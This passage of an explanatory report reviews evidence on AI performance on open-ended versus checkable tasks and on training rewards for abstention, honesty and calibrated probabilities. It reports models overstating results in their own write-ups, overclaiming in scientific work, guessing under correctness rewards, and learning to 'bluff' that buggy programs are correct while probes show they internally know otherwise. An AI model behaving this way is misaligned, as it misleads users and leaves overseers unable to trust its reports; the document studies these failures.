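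The same update included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

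Yet performance on the design task has improved. Newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reach a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". These ratings seem to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, but perhaps a design can meet a minimum standard without being one METR would want to run.

Research projects show a similar gap between doing the work and producing a result that experts accept. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave two unpublished research questions to AI agents, which are models that can run programs and take many steps on their own. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, and any such rate would mean more alongside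 the rate at which experts reject capable human researchers' work on the same questions.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models overstated these results in their written reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that models can invent such methods.

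According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on real tasks assigned by employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. OpenAI's agents therefore succeed about half the time on tasks of roughly two to four hours, while METR's estimate for the best public models on its hardest checkable tasks is 27 hours. The two sets of tasks differ in many ways, so checkability can't explain the whole difference.

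OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a division of labor that fits this pattern. Agents carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommended a similar split for human workers.

### Fluent answers, weaker science

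In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on real scientific requests. The researchers work for K-Dense, which runs an online scientific agent. They gave each model the opening messages of 178 user sessions, with any attached files, for a total of 1,602 runs. A request might include a table of genetic measurements and ask which differences are real. Most such requests have no validated answer.

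Three other language models judged each run on eight qualities, after reading what the agent had done and opening the files it had left. A score of 8 out of 10 meant that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits. No model averaged at least 8 under all three judges. GPT-5.6 Sol came closest, with a pooled average of 8.04, but two of the three judges ranked Claude Opus 5 first.

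Scientific accuracy averaged 6.22 and communication 7.33, and accuracy scored lower than communication for all nine models. The most common fault was overclaiming, which the judges marked in 31.4% of assessments.

The K-Bench scores are the opposite of what we would expect if verifiers had simply made models good at being correct and bad at everything else. Human raters, and reward models trained on their choices, can recognize clear writing without knowing the right answer, but they find it much harder to judge scientific accuracy on a new data set. The K-Bench pattern could therefore partly reflect rewards for approval, which teach a model to present work well even when nobody has checked it. The benchmark can't establish that cause, because Brueckner and colleagues didn't vary how the models learned.

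The scores deserve some caution. A 6 for accuracy and a 7 for communication may not be on the same scale, and the study had no human baseline. Brueckner and colleagues found that the three judges broadly agreed on the order of the models but not on how good the work was in absolute terms, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the claim that models fall short of a scientist's standard. The agents also could not ask follow-up questions about vague requests, as a human colleague would.

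### Less practice, harder work or poor measurement

Models do worse on open-ended tasks than on checkable ones, and the greater difficulty of open-ended tasks for everyone doesn't fully explain the gap. In METR's tests, models that matched skilled humans at coding did not match them at judging arguments. But general difficulty does explain some failures that look like failures of judgment.

In Epoch AI's challenge, the models could run a proposed training method and measure how much it helped, but they still couldn't find an idea as good as the human one. Checkability doesn't fully explain OpenAI's internal results either. According to Udinmwen, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running a trained model. Code is usually among the easier things to test. Novelty, size and missing context can therefore make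 a model fail even where a verifier would work.

The argument that models lag on open-ended tasks because they get too little practice rests mainly on Yin and colleagues. Their small models improved far more on open-ended requests when trained on such requests with a suitable reward, and adding prompts kept helping. If the same holds for larger models, some of the gap in judgment comes from developers' choices and could shrink if they spent more on this training. For harder judgments, though, more prompts would not be enough. A reward model can distinguish helpful hotel recommendations from unhelpful ones because human raters can. To train a model to choose research directions, a developer would need a reward that separates good directions from bad. Models that judge research proposals are still unreliable, so models get less training on such choices because developers lack a good enough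 reward.

Mismeasuring performance on either checkable or open-ended tasks could distort the gap between them. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do at work. Benchmark builders need tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed, so they choose clear-cut ones and leave out the mess of real projects. For the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, Naam reports that projections from benchmark results are 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the figure from Google's.

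Those ratios are less exact than they look, partly because the benchmark figures come from converting scores on a general capability index into METR's time horizons. An 80% success standard is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. If a quarter of the tasks at some length have a missing file or make no sense, even a perfect agent can't succeed at more than 75% of them.

Time horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated them to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, far too little to explain a 33-fold difference. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so METR's evidence of rapid progress is stronger than its evidence for any given model's time horizon.

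A steady trend in time horizons need not mean steady progress in ability. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

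On open-ended tasks, the more likely error is to miss progress. Experts often ask only whether a piece of work is good enough to use, and a model can improve for years while its work still falls short. Suppose a good experiment must meet 14 requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. If that probability is 60%, the model meets all 14 about once in 1,300 attempts. At 80% it succeeds 4% of the time, at 95% about half the time, and at 99% about 87% of the time. Someone who counted only usable experiments would barely notice the improvement from 60% to 80%.

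Twelve models, released over about three years, each made three attempts to reproduce a 2018 experiment on AI safety. In that experiment, two programs take turns revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, with one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. A correct reproduction had to meet 14 requirements. Almost no attempt before GPT-5 met all 14, which makes the ability look sudden, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. Some later attempts failed because of details such as a missing minus sign, which made the two opponents cooperate.

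The early attempts were so poor that an automatic check would have given them nearly equal scores, which is the same problem that equal scores cause in GRPO. Once models could write partly correct versions, the same 14 requirements separated better attempts from worse ones and could have served as a reward. A task that looks uncheckable may sometimes be too hard for current models.

That argument is limited because the experiment already existed, so somebody who knew its design could list the 14 requirements. For the child allowance, or for a research direction that nobody has tried, experts can list signs of careful work, such as considering other explanations, but they can't list the features of the right answer. One programming-heavy task with three attempts per model is also weak evidence of how fast judgment improves elsewhere.

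METR's ratings of evaluation designs come closer to measuring the judgments at issue. They rose from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year, which suggests that the gap is narrowing on that task. But they don't show whether it is narrowing as fast as coding is improving, because a few verbal grades can't be converted into a doubling time. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

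## What models say when the checker cannot settle the question

The simplest verifier reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of solving a mathematics problem, a guess scores 0.1 on average and abstaining scores 0. Even a guess with no chance of being right scores the same as abstaining, so under this reward guessing is always at least as good on average.

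Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, make the same argument about benchmarks, most of which score abstention as a mistake. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but this did not improve its accuracy score.

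A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L and abstention earns 0, then an answer with chance q of being right earns q − L(1 − q) on average. This is positive when

q > L / (1 + L)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being correct is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. A developer can create the same incentive as a penalty of L by not penalizing errors and rewarding abstention with L/(1 + L).

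Telling a model the scoring rule doesn't ensure that it follows the rule. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, how much credit they would get for abstaining on SimpleQA. The models abstained more as the credit rose. But when the rule was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 for each wrong answer, all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

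The threshold also assumes that someone grades the answer during training, which nobody can do for the child allowance. The model's answer about the allowance depends partly on how it was trained to answer questions that can be graded.

### Refusals after training on solvable problems

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured one such habit, answering unanswerable questions. They took about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of them unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact. In one problem, somebody writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one. The altered version gives the average of the remaining numbers but not where the numbers start. After ordinary training, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's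 alterations and found that about 87% were sound.

The researchers trained four models on the original problems, then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions. Every training prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The models earned a reward only for answering a solvable problem correctly or replying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one.

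Ordinary training reduced refusals in all four models, in some cases by more than 80%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. The first figure in each table cell was measured after ordinary training, and the second after training with the 10% mixture.

| Model | Refusals, unanswerable word problems | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, MATH-500 |
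|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% |

None of the models refused often to begin with, and ordinary training made them refuse even less. Adding unanswerable problems to the training mixture made three of them refuse much more often than they had at the start. The smallest model needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems before it refused reliably. At 10%, accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell only a little, but when half the problems were unanswerable, the Llama model's average accuracy fell from about 36% to 25%.

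The ordinary training set contained no deliberately unanswerable problems, so the model's loss of refusals on them was a side effect of training on other problems, where saying "I don't know" was never rewarded. The learned habit of refusing may also depend on the prompt inviting the model to say "I don't know", as it did in Wang, Yang and colleagues' experiment.

### Paying for "I don't know"

A common remedy is to give a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error. Kalai and colleagues write this penalty, λ, as L. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two methods of this kind. TruthRL sets the penalty at 1, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty, because each penalty sets a single confidence threshold for answering.

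In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and varied the reward for "I don't know". If that reward is *a*, answering is better when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + *a*)/2. They trained two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

| Pay for "I don't know" | Chance needed to answer | Granite abstains | Qwen abstains |
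|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Before training, Granite answered about 47% of the questions correctly and Qwen 67.5%. Granite abstained much more often once the required chance of being correct exceeded its average accuracy, while Qwen's accuracy stayed just above the highest requirement. The test had only about 100 questions, so the percentages are rough.

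Rewarding abstention can also have no effect. On mathematics problems without answer options, Granite said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time before training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model produces, and Granite never abstained after training with an abstention reward of −0.25.

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a more useful kind of abstention. On an unanswerable question, the model earns 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly identifies what is missing, as judged by a second language model. On an answerable question, it earns 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and -1 for "I don't know".

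This reward still encourages guessing on questions that are merely hard. Suppose a model can't solve a problem and can't tell whether it is unanswerable. If the model could name the missing fact, abstaining would have a higher expected reward than guessing only if the problem were more than 50% likely to be unanswerable. If it couldn't, the threshold would be 77%. The reward therefore trains a model to recognize defective questions more than the limits of its own ability.

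This reward works fairly well. The researchers trained a small Qwen model, first on worked examples and then with the reward. Afterward, it refused 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and correctly explained what was missing in 55.1% of cases, up from 0.6%. Its accuracy on answerable questions also rose, from 48.8% to 57.2%, but a version trained without any unanswerable questions reached 67.5% accuracy on the answerable ones while refusing only 4.4% of the unanswerable ones. When the researchers removed the penalty for false claims of ignorance, the model answered "I don't know" to 36.2% of the answerable questions.

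### A claim that no test can confirm

Sometimes a checker can confirm one answer to a question but not the opposite one. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study a model that must say whether a program is correct. One of their programs should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression, but it uses n − 2 instead of n − 1. With a first term of 1, a step of 2 and n = 5, it returns 7 instead of 9. A model that calls the program buggy can give this input as a counterexample, and a machine can confirm the error instantly. But if a model calls a program correct, no set of tests can prove it, because a bug may appear on an input nobody tried.

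Their reward pays b whenever the model answers "correct", and r when it answers "buggy" with a counterexample that works. Everything else earns 0. On a program with a bug, "correct" is a bluff that earns b every time. If the model's counterexamples work with probability p, an honest attempt earns p·r on average. The simplest prediction is that honesty survives training when

p·r / b > 1

One of the models, a Qwen coding model, produced working counterexamples 73.5% of the time before reinforcement learning. Suppose b is 0.3 and half the answers in a GRPO group are bluffs. If r is 0.388, an honest attempt earns 0.735 × 0.388 = 0.285 on average, slightly less than the 0.3 a bluff earns, so training favors bluffing. If r is 0.817, an honest attempt earns 0.60 on average and training favors honesty. This calculation uses a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward without dividing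 by the standard deviation. Dividing would move the threshold at which training switches from favoring bluffing to favoring honesty.

The simple prediction leaves out the programs that really are correct. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and rewarding it also makes the model more likely to say "correct" about buggy programs. To account for this, Bottman and Oblomkov derive a fuller condition for a training step to make the model more honest:

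p̃·r / b > 1 + κ, where κ = s · (W_o·c) / (W_t·b)

Here κ is the pull from the correct programs, and its parts are as follows.

- W_t and W_o measure how undecided the model still is about the buggy programs and the correct ones. A program counts most if the model gives each verdict half the time, and hardly at all if it nearly always gives the same verdict.
- p̃ is the success rate of counterexamples, averaged with the most weight on the buggy programs the model is undecided about.
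- c is what the model loses by calling a correct program buggy. In the programming task this equals b.
- s measures how strongly an update on a correct program changes the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy program. It is a ratio of two averages of the product u · v from the spillover formula.

For both coding models, κ was close to 1 at the start, so p·r/b had to reach about 2.1 for honesty to rise immediately. As a model becomes settled on the correct programs, W_o shrinks and κ falls toward zero. A ratio between 1 and 2.1 should therefore make the model bluff more at first and then recover, as long as it hasn't stopped producing counterexamples altogether.

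Spillover also works in the other direction. If the reward for finding bugs is too high, the model starts reporting them in programs that have none. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that this would happen above a ratio of about 2.2. They tested the prediction on the Qwen model and on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini:

| p·r/b | Qwen: bugs reported | Qwen: correct programs accepted | Phi: bugs reported | Phi: correct programs accepted |
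|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 1.25, bug reports fell to 0% for Qwen and 7% for Phi, then rose again and were still rising when training ended. At a ratio of 3, both models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Almost no ratio made the models more honest from the start without also making them call correct programs buggy. Each figure comes from a single run, so the pattern across ratios is more reliable than any one number.

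### Why the check matters as well as the payment

The researchers ran more repetitions on puzzles in Datalog, a simple logic language. The model receives facts and rules and must determine whether a goal follows from them. A machine can check either answer, using a proof to show that the goal follows or a complete list of everything that follows to show that it doesn't. They still gave a reward of 0.6 for an unproved claim that the goal follows, to imitate the problem with programs.

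No run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. At ratios just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model improved fast enough. At a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in all four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The share of honest attempts that passed the check had risen from 77% to about 87%, so honesty earned more reward than bluffing.

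A control experiment shows that the check caused the recovery. In four matching runs, the researchers rewarded honest answers at random instead of checking whether the supporting list was valid, and kept the average reward at the start the same. The share of honest answers fell to 1% or less in all four. Random rewards did not train the model to produce better lists, so honest attempts never came to earn more reward than bluffs.

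The models that ended up bluffing still held information that distinguished the two kinds of puzzle, but their answers no longer reflected it. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe, a simple formula that predicts the true answer from a model's internal activity. In ten collapsed models, the same probe still scored a puzzle whose goal follows higher than one whose goal doesn't at least 92% of the time.

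### How a penalty can silence a model

The same analysis applies to abstention, because a checker can't confirm "I don't know" either. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. GRPO compares answers only with others in their group, so adding λ to every reward changes nothing. Abstaining then always gets λ, and a correct answer gets 1 + λ. The ratio p·r/b becomes p(1 + λ)/λ, which equals 1 when λ = p/(1 − p).

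Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on a small Qwen model that answered 70.1% of grade-school mathematics problems correctly, which puts the critical penalty at 2.34. Before training, the model abstained on 2% of problems.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Chance needed to answer | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | At least 99% (two runs) |

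At the highest penalty, the model abstained on every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A model that applied the threshold to each problem would have answered most of those. At low penalties, the model made the opposite error and kept answering problems where its chance of being correct was below the threshold. The formula L/(1 + L) describes the best policy, but in these runs the trained model came closer to making one decision for the whole set, based on average accuracy.

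Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) saw the same collapse in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, where they used a reward of 1 for success, 0.4 for abstention and 0 for an error. One small Qwen model learned to abstain on every training problem. They explain that once a model nearly always abstains, it attempts too few answers for training to reinforce the good ones.

Their solution is to maximize a different quantity:

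(1 − c)·log P(success) + c·log(1 − P(error))

A higher c makes the model more cautious. The logarithm gives rare successes much more weight, so training can still restore a model that has almost stopped answering. A somewhat larger Qwen model was trained this way, with its level of caution set in the prompt. Between the least and most cautious settings, errors on AIME problems fell from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only about 3 percentage points. These figures imply that the model abstained on at least 73% of the problems at the most cautious setting, and that it would otherwise have got nearly all of those wrong. So only particular training methods make a model stop answering altogether, and developers can avoid this when there are correct answers to reward.

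### The default payment

On the child allowance question, nothing the model writes about the next fifty years can pass a check, so p is zero and an honest attempt at a verifiable answer gets no reward. The developer might still reward the model for committing to a judgment, with a default reward of d, or for abstaining, with a reward of a.

If d, the default reward for an unchecked claim, is larger than a, the reward for abstaining, training pushes the model to make a claim whether or not it has good grounds. The coding model that earned 0.3 for calling any program correct had this incentive. If a is larger, training pushes the model toward silence. Rewarding the share of an answer's claims that have support has a similar effect, even with no reward for abstaining, because it favors leaving judgments out. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the default reward, since a generous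 one encourages bluffing and a reward of zero encourages silence.

Whether a reward is too generous depends on what the alternatives earn. The reward of 0.3 was too generous when a working counterexample earned 0.388, but not when one earned 0.817. If both d and a are zero, as under a plain correctness reward, training on the allowance question doesn't push the model in either direction. Its answer then depends on spillover from other questions, which Song and colleagues' results suggest favors confident answers.

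A developer could remove the direct pressure by setting d equal to a, but this would not improve the judgments. A forecast based on decades of evidence about family policy would earn the same reward, d, as a number picked at random.

### Missing information and missing outcomes

Abstention is the right response to the blackboard problem because the problem doesn't include enough information to work out the erased number. "Will a child allowance reduce poverty?" is similarly incomplete if the person asking doesn't say which country the allowance is for or how much it pays. A helpful model would ask for those details, as Abstain-R1's reward encourages.

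The person might then supply the details and ask how likely the allowance is to cut child poverty by a tenth in fifty years. The question is now fully specified, but the outcome hasn't happened yet. Evidence from existing allowances bears on it, and a government deciding this year would want to know whether the chance is nearer 20% or 80%. "I don't know" may be an honest answer, but it leaves out whatever the model can infer from that evidence.

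Studies of abstention often treat these two kinds of question alike. SelfAware, the set of factual questions in Song and colleagues' experiment, includes "where are all aliens located?" and counts only a refusal as correct. Liang and colleagues define unanswerable questions to include those whose answer is "objectively unavailable". Arora and colleagues tested whether training a model on mathematics carried over to AbstentionBench, whose unanswerable questions include unknown ones and cover medicine, history and morality. The score rose from 0.472 to 0.677 as they made the model more cautious, but a higher score means only that the model abstained more often when it should. None of these tests gives credit for a well-judged probability on a question that nobody can yet answer.

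Rewards for stated probabilities, which the next section covers, come closer to handling such a question. But when Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyze these rewards for language models in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, they assume that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers. Bottman and Oblomkov say they haven't tested their threshold on open-ended tasks.

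None of these studies tests whether training makes models better or worse at calibrated judgments on unresolvable questions. A developer could test this by adapting the experiment suggested for verifier's law, which withholds the known outcomes of forecasting questions during training. The developer would train several copies of one model, each with a different default reward for an unconfirmed forecast. Comparing the copies' probabilities with the outcomes afterwards would show whether the reward changed only how often they committed to a forecast or also how well they judged.

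## Proper scoring rules and what they leave unrewarded

A developer who wants to train a model to give good probabilities instead of "I don't know" needs a formula that turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a score. The obvious formula, which sets the score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, encourages exaggeration. The forecasting platform Metaculus illustrates this in its *Scores FAQ* with a fair die, which has about a 17% chance of landing on six. A forecaster who says 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who says 5% scores 0.80.

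Under a proper scoring rule, no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Suppose she reports a probability q that an event will occur. The two most common proper rules are:

- **The Brier score**, the squared difference between q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. This is a loss, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't.
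- **The logarithmic score**, the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Higher is better. A forecast of 70% scores −0.36 if the event occurs and −1.20 if it doesn't.

The proof that the Brier score is proper takes two lines. If the forecaster believes the chance is p but reports q, her expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q²

= p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

A forecaster's report q does not affect the first term of her expected loss, p(1 − p), and the second term is zero only when q equals her belief p. Misreporting therefore raises her expected loss by exactly (p − q)². If she believes 70% and reports 90%, it rises from 0.21 to 0.25.

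The logarithmic score penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. Metaculus points out that raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the logarithmic score by only 0.009 if the event occurs, but worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't. The same change adds less than 0.02 to the Brier loss if the event doesn't occur.

### The general form

There are infinitely many proper rules, and all of them come from convex functions, which are curves that bend upward like a bowl. McCarthy published a first version of this result in 1956, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), and the statistician Leonard Savage's name is attached to the usual form. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, proved a rigorous and more general version. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster who believes p. Apart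 from technical conditions, a rule is proper exactly when G is convex and the score for reporting q is

S(q, y) = G(q) + (y − q) · G′(q)

Here y is the outcome, 1 or 0, and G′(q) is the slope of the curve at q. A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects y to average p, so her expected score for reporting q is G(q) + (p − q) · G′(q). This is the height at p of the tangent to the curve at q. A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, q = p, which gives G(p). When scores are written so that higher is better, G(p) is −p(1 − p) for the Brier score and p·ln p + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p) for the logarithmic score.

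The curve also determines where errors are penalized most. A small misreport lowers the expected score by about half the curvature of G at p, multiplied by (p − q)². The Brier curve has the same curvature everywhere, but the logarithmic curve is about 25 times as curved at 1% as at 50%, so the logarithmic rule gives forecasters a much stronger incentive to distinguish rare events from very rare ones.

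The same convexity also rewards research. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and could read some studies that would move her to either 80% or 20%, with equal chances. Reading them would lower her expected Brier loss by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. Convexity ensures that, on average, additional evidence never worsens an honest forecaster's score.

### Which questions a forecaster takes up

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score on a given question when she reports her true belief, but it gives her no reason to choose an important question. An honest forecaster expects a Brier loss of 0.25 on a 50-50 question and only 0.0475 on one where she is 95% sure. If a sponsor ranks forecasters by their average loss on questions they chose themselves, they can win by choosing easy ones. Even someone who says 80% about events that are really 95% likely has an expected loss of 0.07,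 far lower than the 0.25 expected from perfect judgment on 50-50 questions.

Switching to another proper rule doesn't solve this. Under any strictly proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected reward is a strictly convex function of the probability p they report, so it is highest at 0 or 1, where the forecaster is already certain. For example, if a sponsor pays 0.25 minus the Brier loss, an honest forecaster expects (p − 0.5)², which is about 0.20 on the 95% question and zero on the 50% question.

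Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when forecasters answer the same questions. Weather forecasters often adjust for difficulty by measuring improvement over a reference forecast, such as the historical frequency of rain on that date. But the resulting "skill score" is generally not proper, even when it is calculated from a proper scoring rule. With a skill score based on the Brier score, the gain from reporting a probability other than the one you believe becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

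In its tournaments, Metaculus adds up each person's advantage over the other forecasters and gives zero for skipped questions. Easy questions add little to a forecaster's score because everyone does well on them. This rewards forecasters for choosing questions on which they know more than their rivals, which may not be the questions the sponsor most needs answered. *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017) found that good forecasters tended to answer more questions than bad ones. A forecaster's choice of questions therefore gives information about skill that ordinary scoring doesn't capture.

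A sponsor could also pay a fixed bonus for answering an important question. The bonus doesn't depend on the reported probability, so forecasters still maximize their expected payment by reporting the probability they believe. But someone has to decide which questions are important, because the scoring rule doesn't measure importance.

A language model in training can choose which answer to give to an open-ended question, even though it doesn't choose its prompts. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on questions such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The model gave one answer and a probability q that it was right. The reward, a version of the Brier score, was 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports q = p, the expected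 reward is p². A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected reward of 0.01, only slightly more than the 0 for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence.

When trained on this reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. The researchers then added 1 point for a correct answer, which raised the expected value of the 10% guess to 0.11 without changing the best probability to report. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4% of samples, and accuracy rose without worsening the Brier measure. Rewarding accuracy alone produced probabilities that scored worse on average than reporting zero confidence on every question would have.

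### When the answer affects whether a question counts

Propriety also assumes that the sponsor will score the forecast whatever the answer is. Forecasting platforms and developers often annul questions whose outcome they can't establish, and this can reward dishonest forecasts if one answer is easier to establish than the other.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a company secretly broke a safety rule. If it did, there is an 80% chance that investigators will document the breach. If it didn't, there is a 20% chance that an audit will clear the company. The sponsor voids the question if neither happens.

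| | Breach | No breach |
|---|---|---|
| Documented and scored | 24% | 14% |
| Annulled | 6% | 56% |

Only the first row affects the forecaster's score. In that row, a breach occurred in 24 of every 38 cases, so her best report is 63%, more than twice her true belief. If annulled cases count as zero loss, reporting 63% instead of her true belief lowers her expected Brier loss from 0.130 to 0.088.

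This doesn't depend on using the Brier score. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain what happens when a proper score is multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome. The best report is then no longer the forecaster's belief but

(weight × belief) / (sum of weight × belief over all outcomes)

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, this formula gives the 63%. A calibration check would also favor the dishonest forecaster, because it would use the same scored cases. In those cases, events that the dishonest forecaster put at 63% would occur 63% of the time, while the honest forecaster's 30% would look like a serious underestimate.

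Lerch and colleagues were mainly concerned with public judgments of forecasters, which often follow a disaster. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, journalists celebrated economists who had predicted it. In a simulation, the researchers compared a forecaster who made the best possible use of the evidence with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the good forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Among only the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

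One remedy is to score the annulled cases too. The sponsor could ask for the probabilities of a documented breach, a documented clearance and no documentation, and apply a proper rule to all three. The honest answer would be 24%, 14% and 62%. But this forecast is about what investigators will find, and the sponsor could work out the 30% chance of a breach only if it knew how often each kind of case gets documented.

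Timing can create the same bias. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. That question can resolve early only as Yes, so a forecaster could gain by starting near 100% and lowering the forecast later. The platform prevents this by averaging in a score of zero for the period between an early resolution and the planned closing date. A developer who collected such questions in 2026 and kept only the resolved ones would have a training set in which every answer was Yes.

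If annulment is random, the weights are equal and cancel out, so forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, but the reward for work shrinks. If only one question in ten resolves, the expected reward for the reading falls from 0.09 to 0.009. A forecaster who needs an expected reward of more than 0.05 to justify the reading will do it only if the chance of resolution is above about 56%. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* adds that annulment annoys people who have already put work into a question, which may discourage them from taking part.

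When only one question in ten resolves, a sponsor can restore the average incentive by paying ten times as much on that question, though this makes the payment riskier. Lehmann's proposal to replicate only some of the studies in a forecasting exercise depends on this kind of random resolution. No multiplier works for the fifty-year allowance forecast, because it cannot resolve before the training run ends.

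### Training models on events that have already happened

Developers can apply these rules to past events, so they don't have to wait for outcomes. They can take a model whose training data end before a past event, show it news published before the event, ask for a probability, and score that probability against the known outcome.

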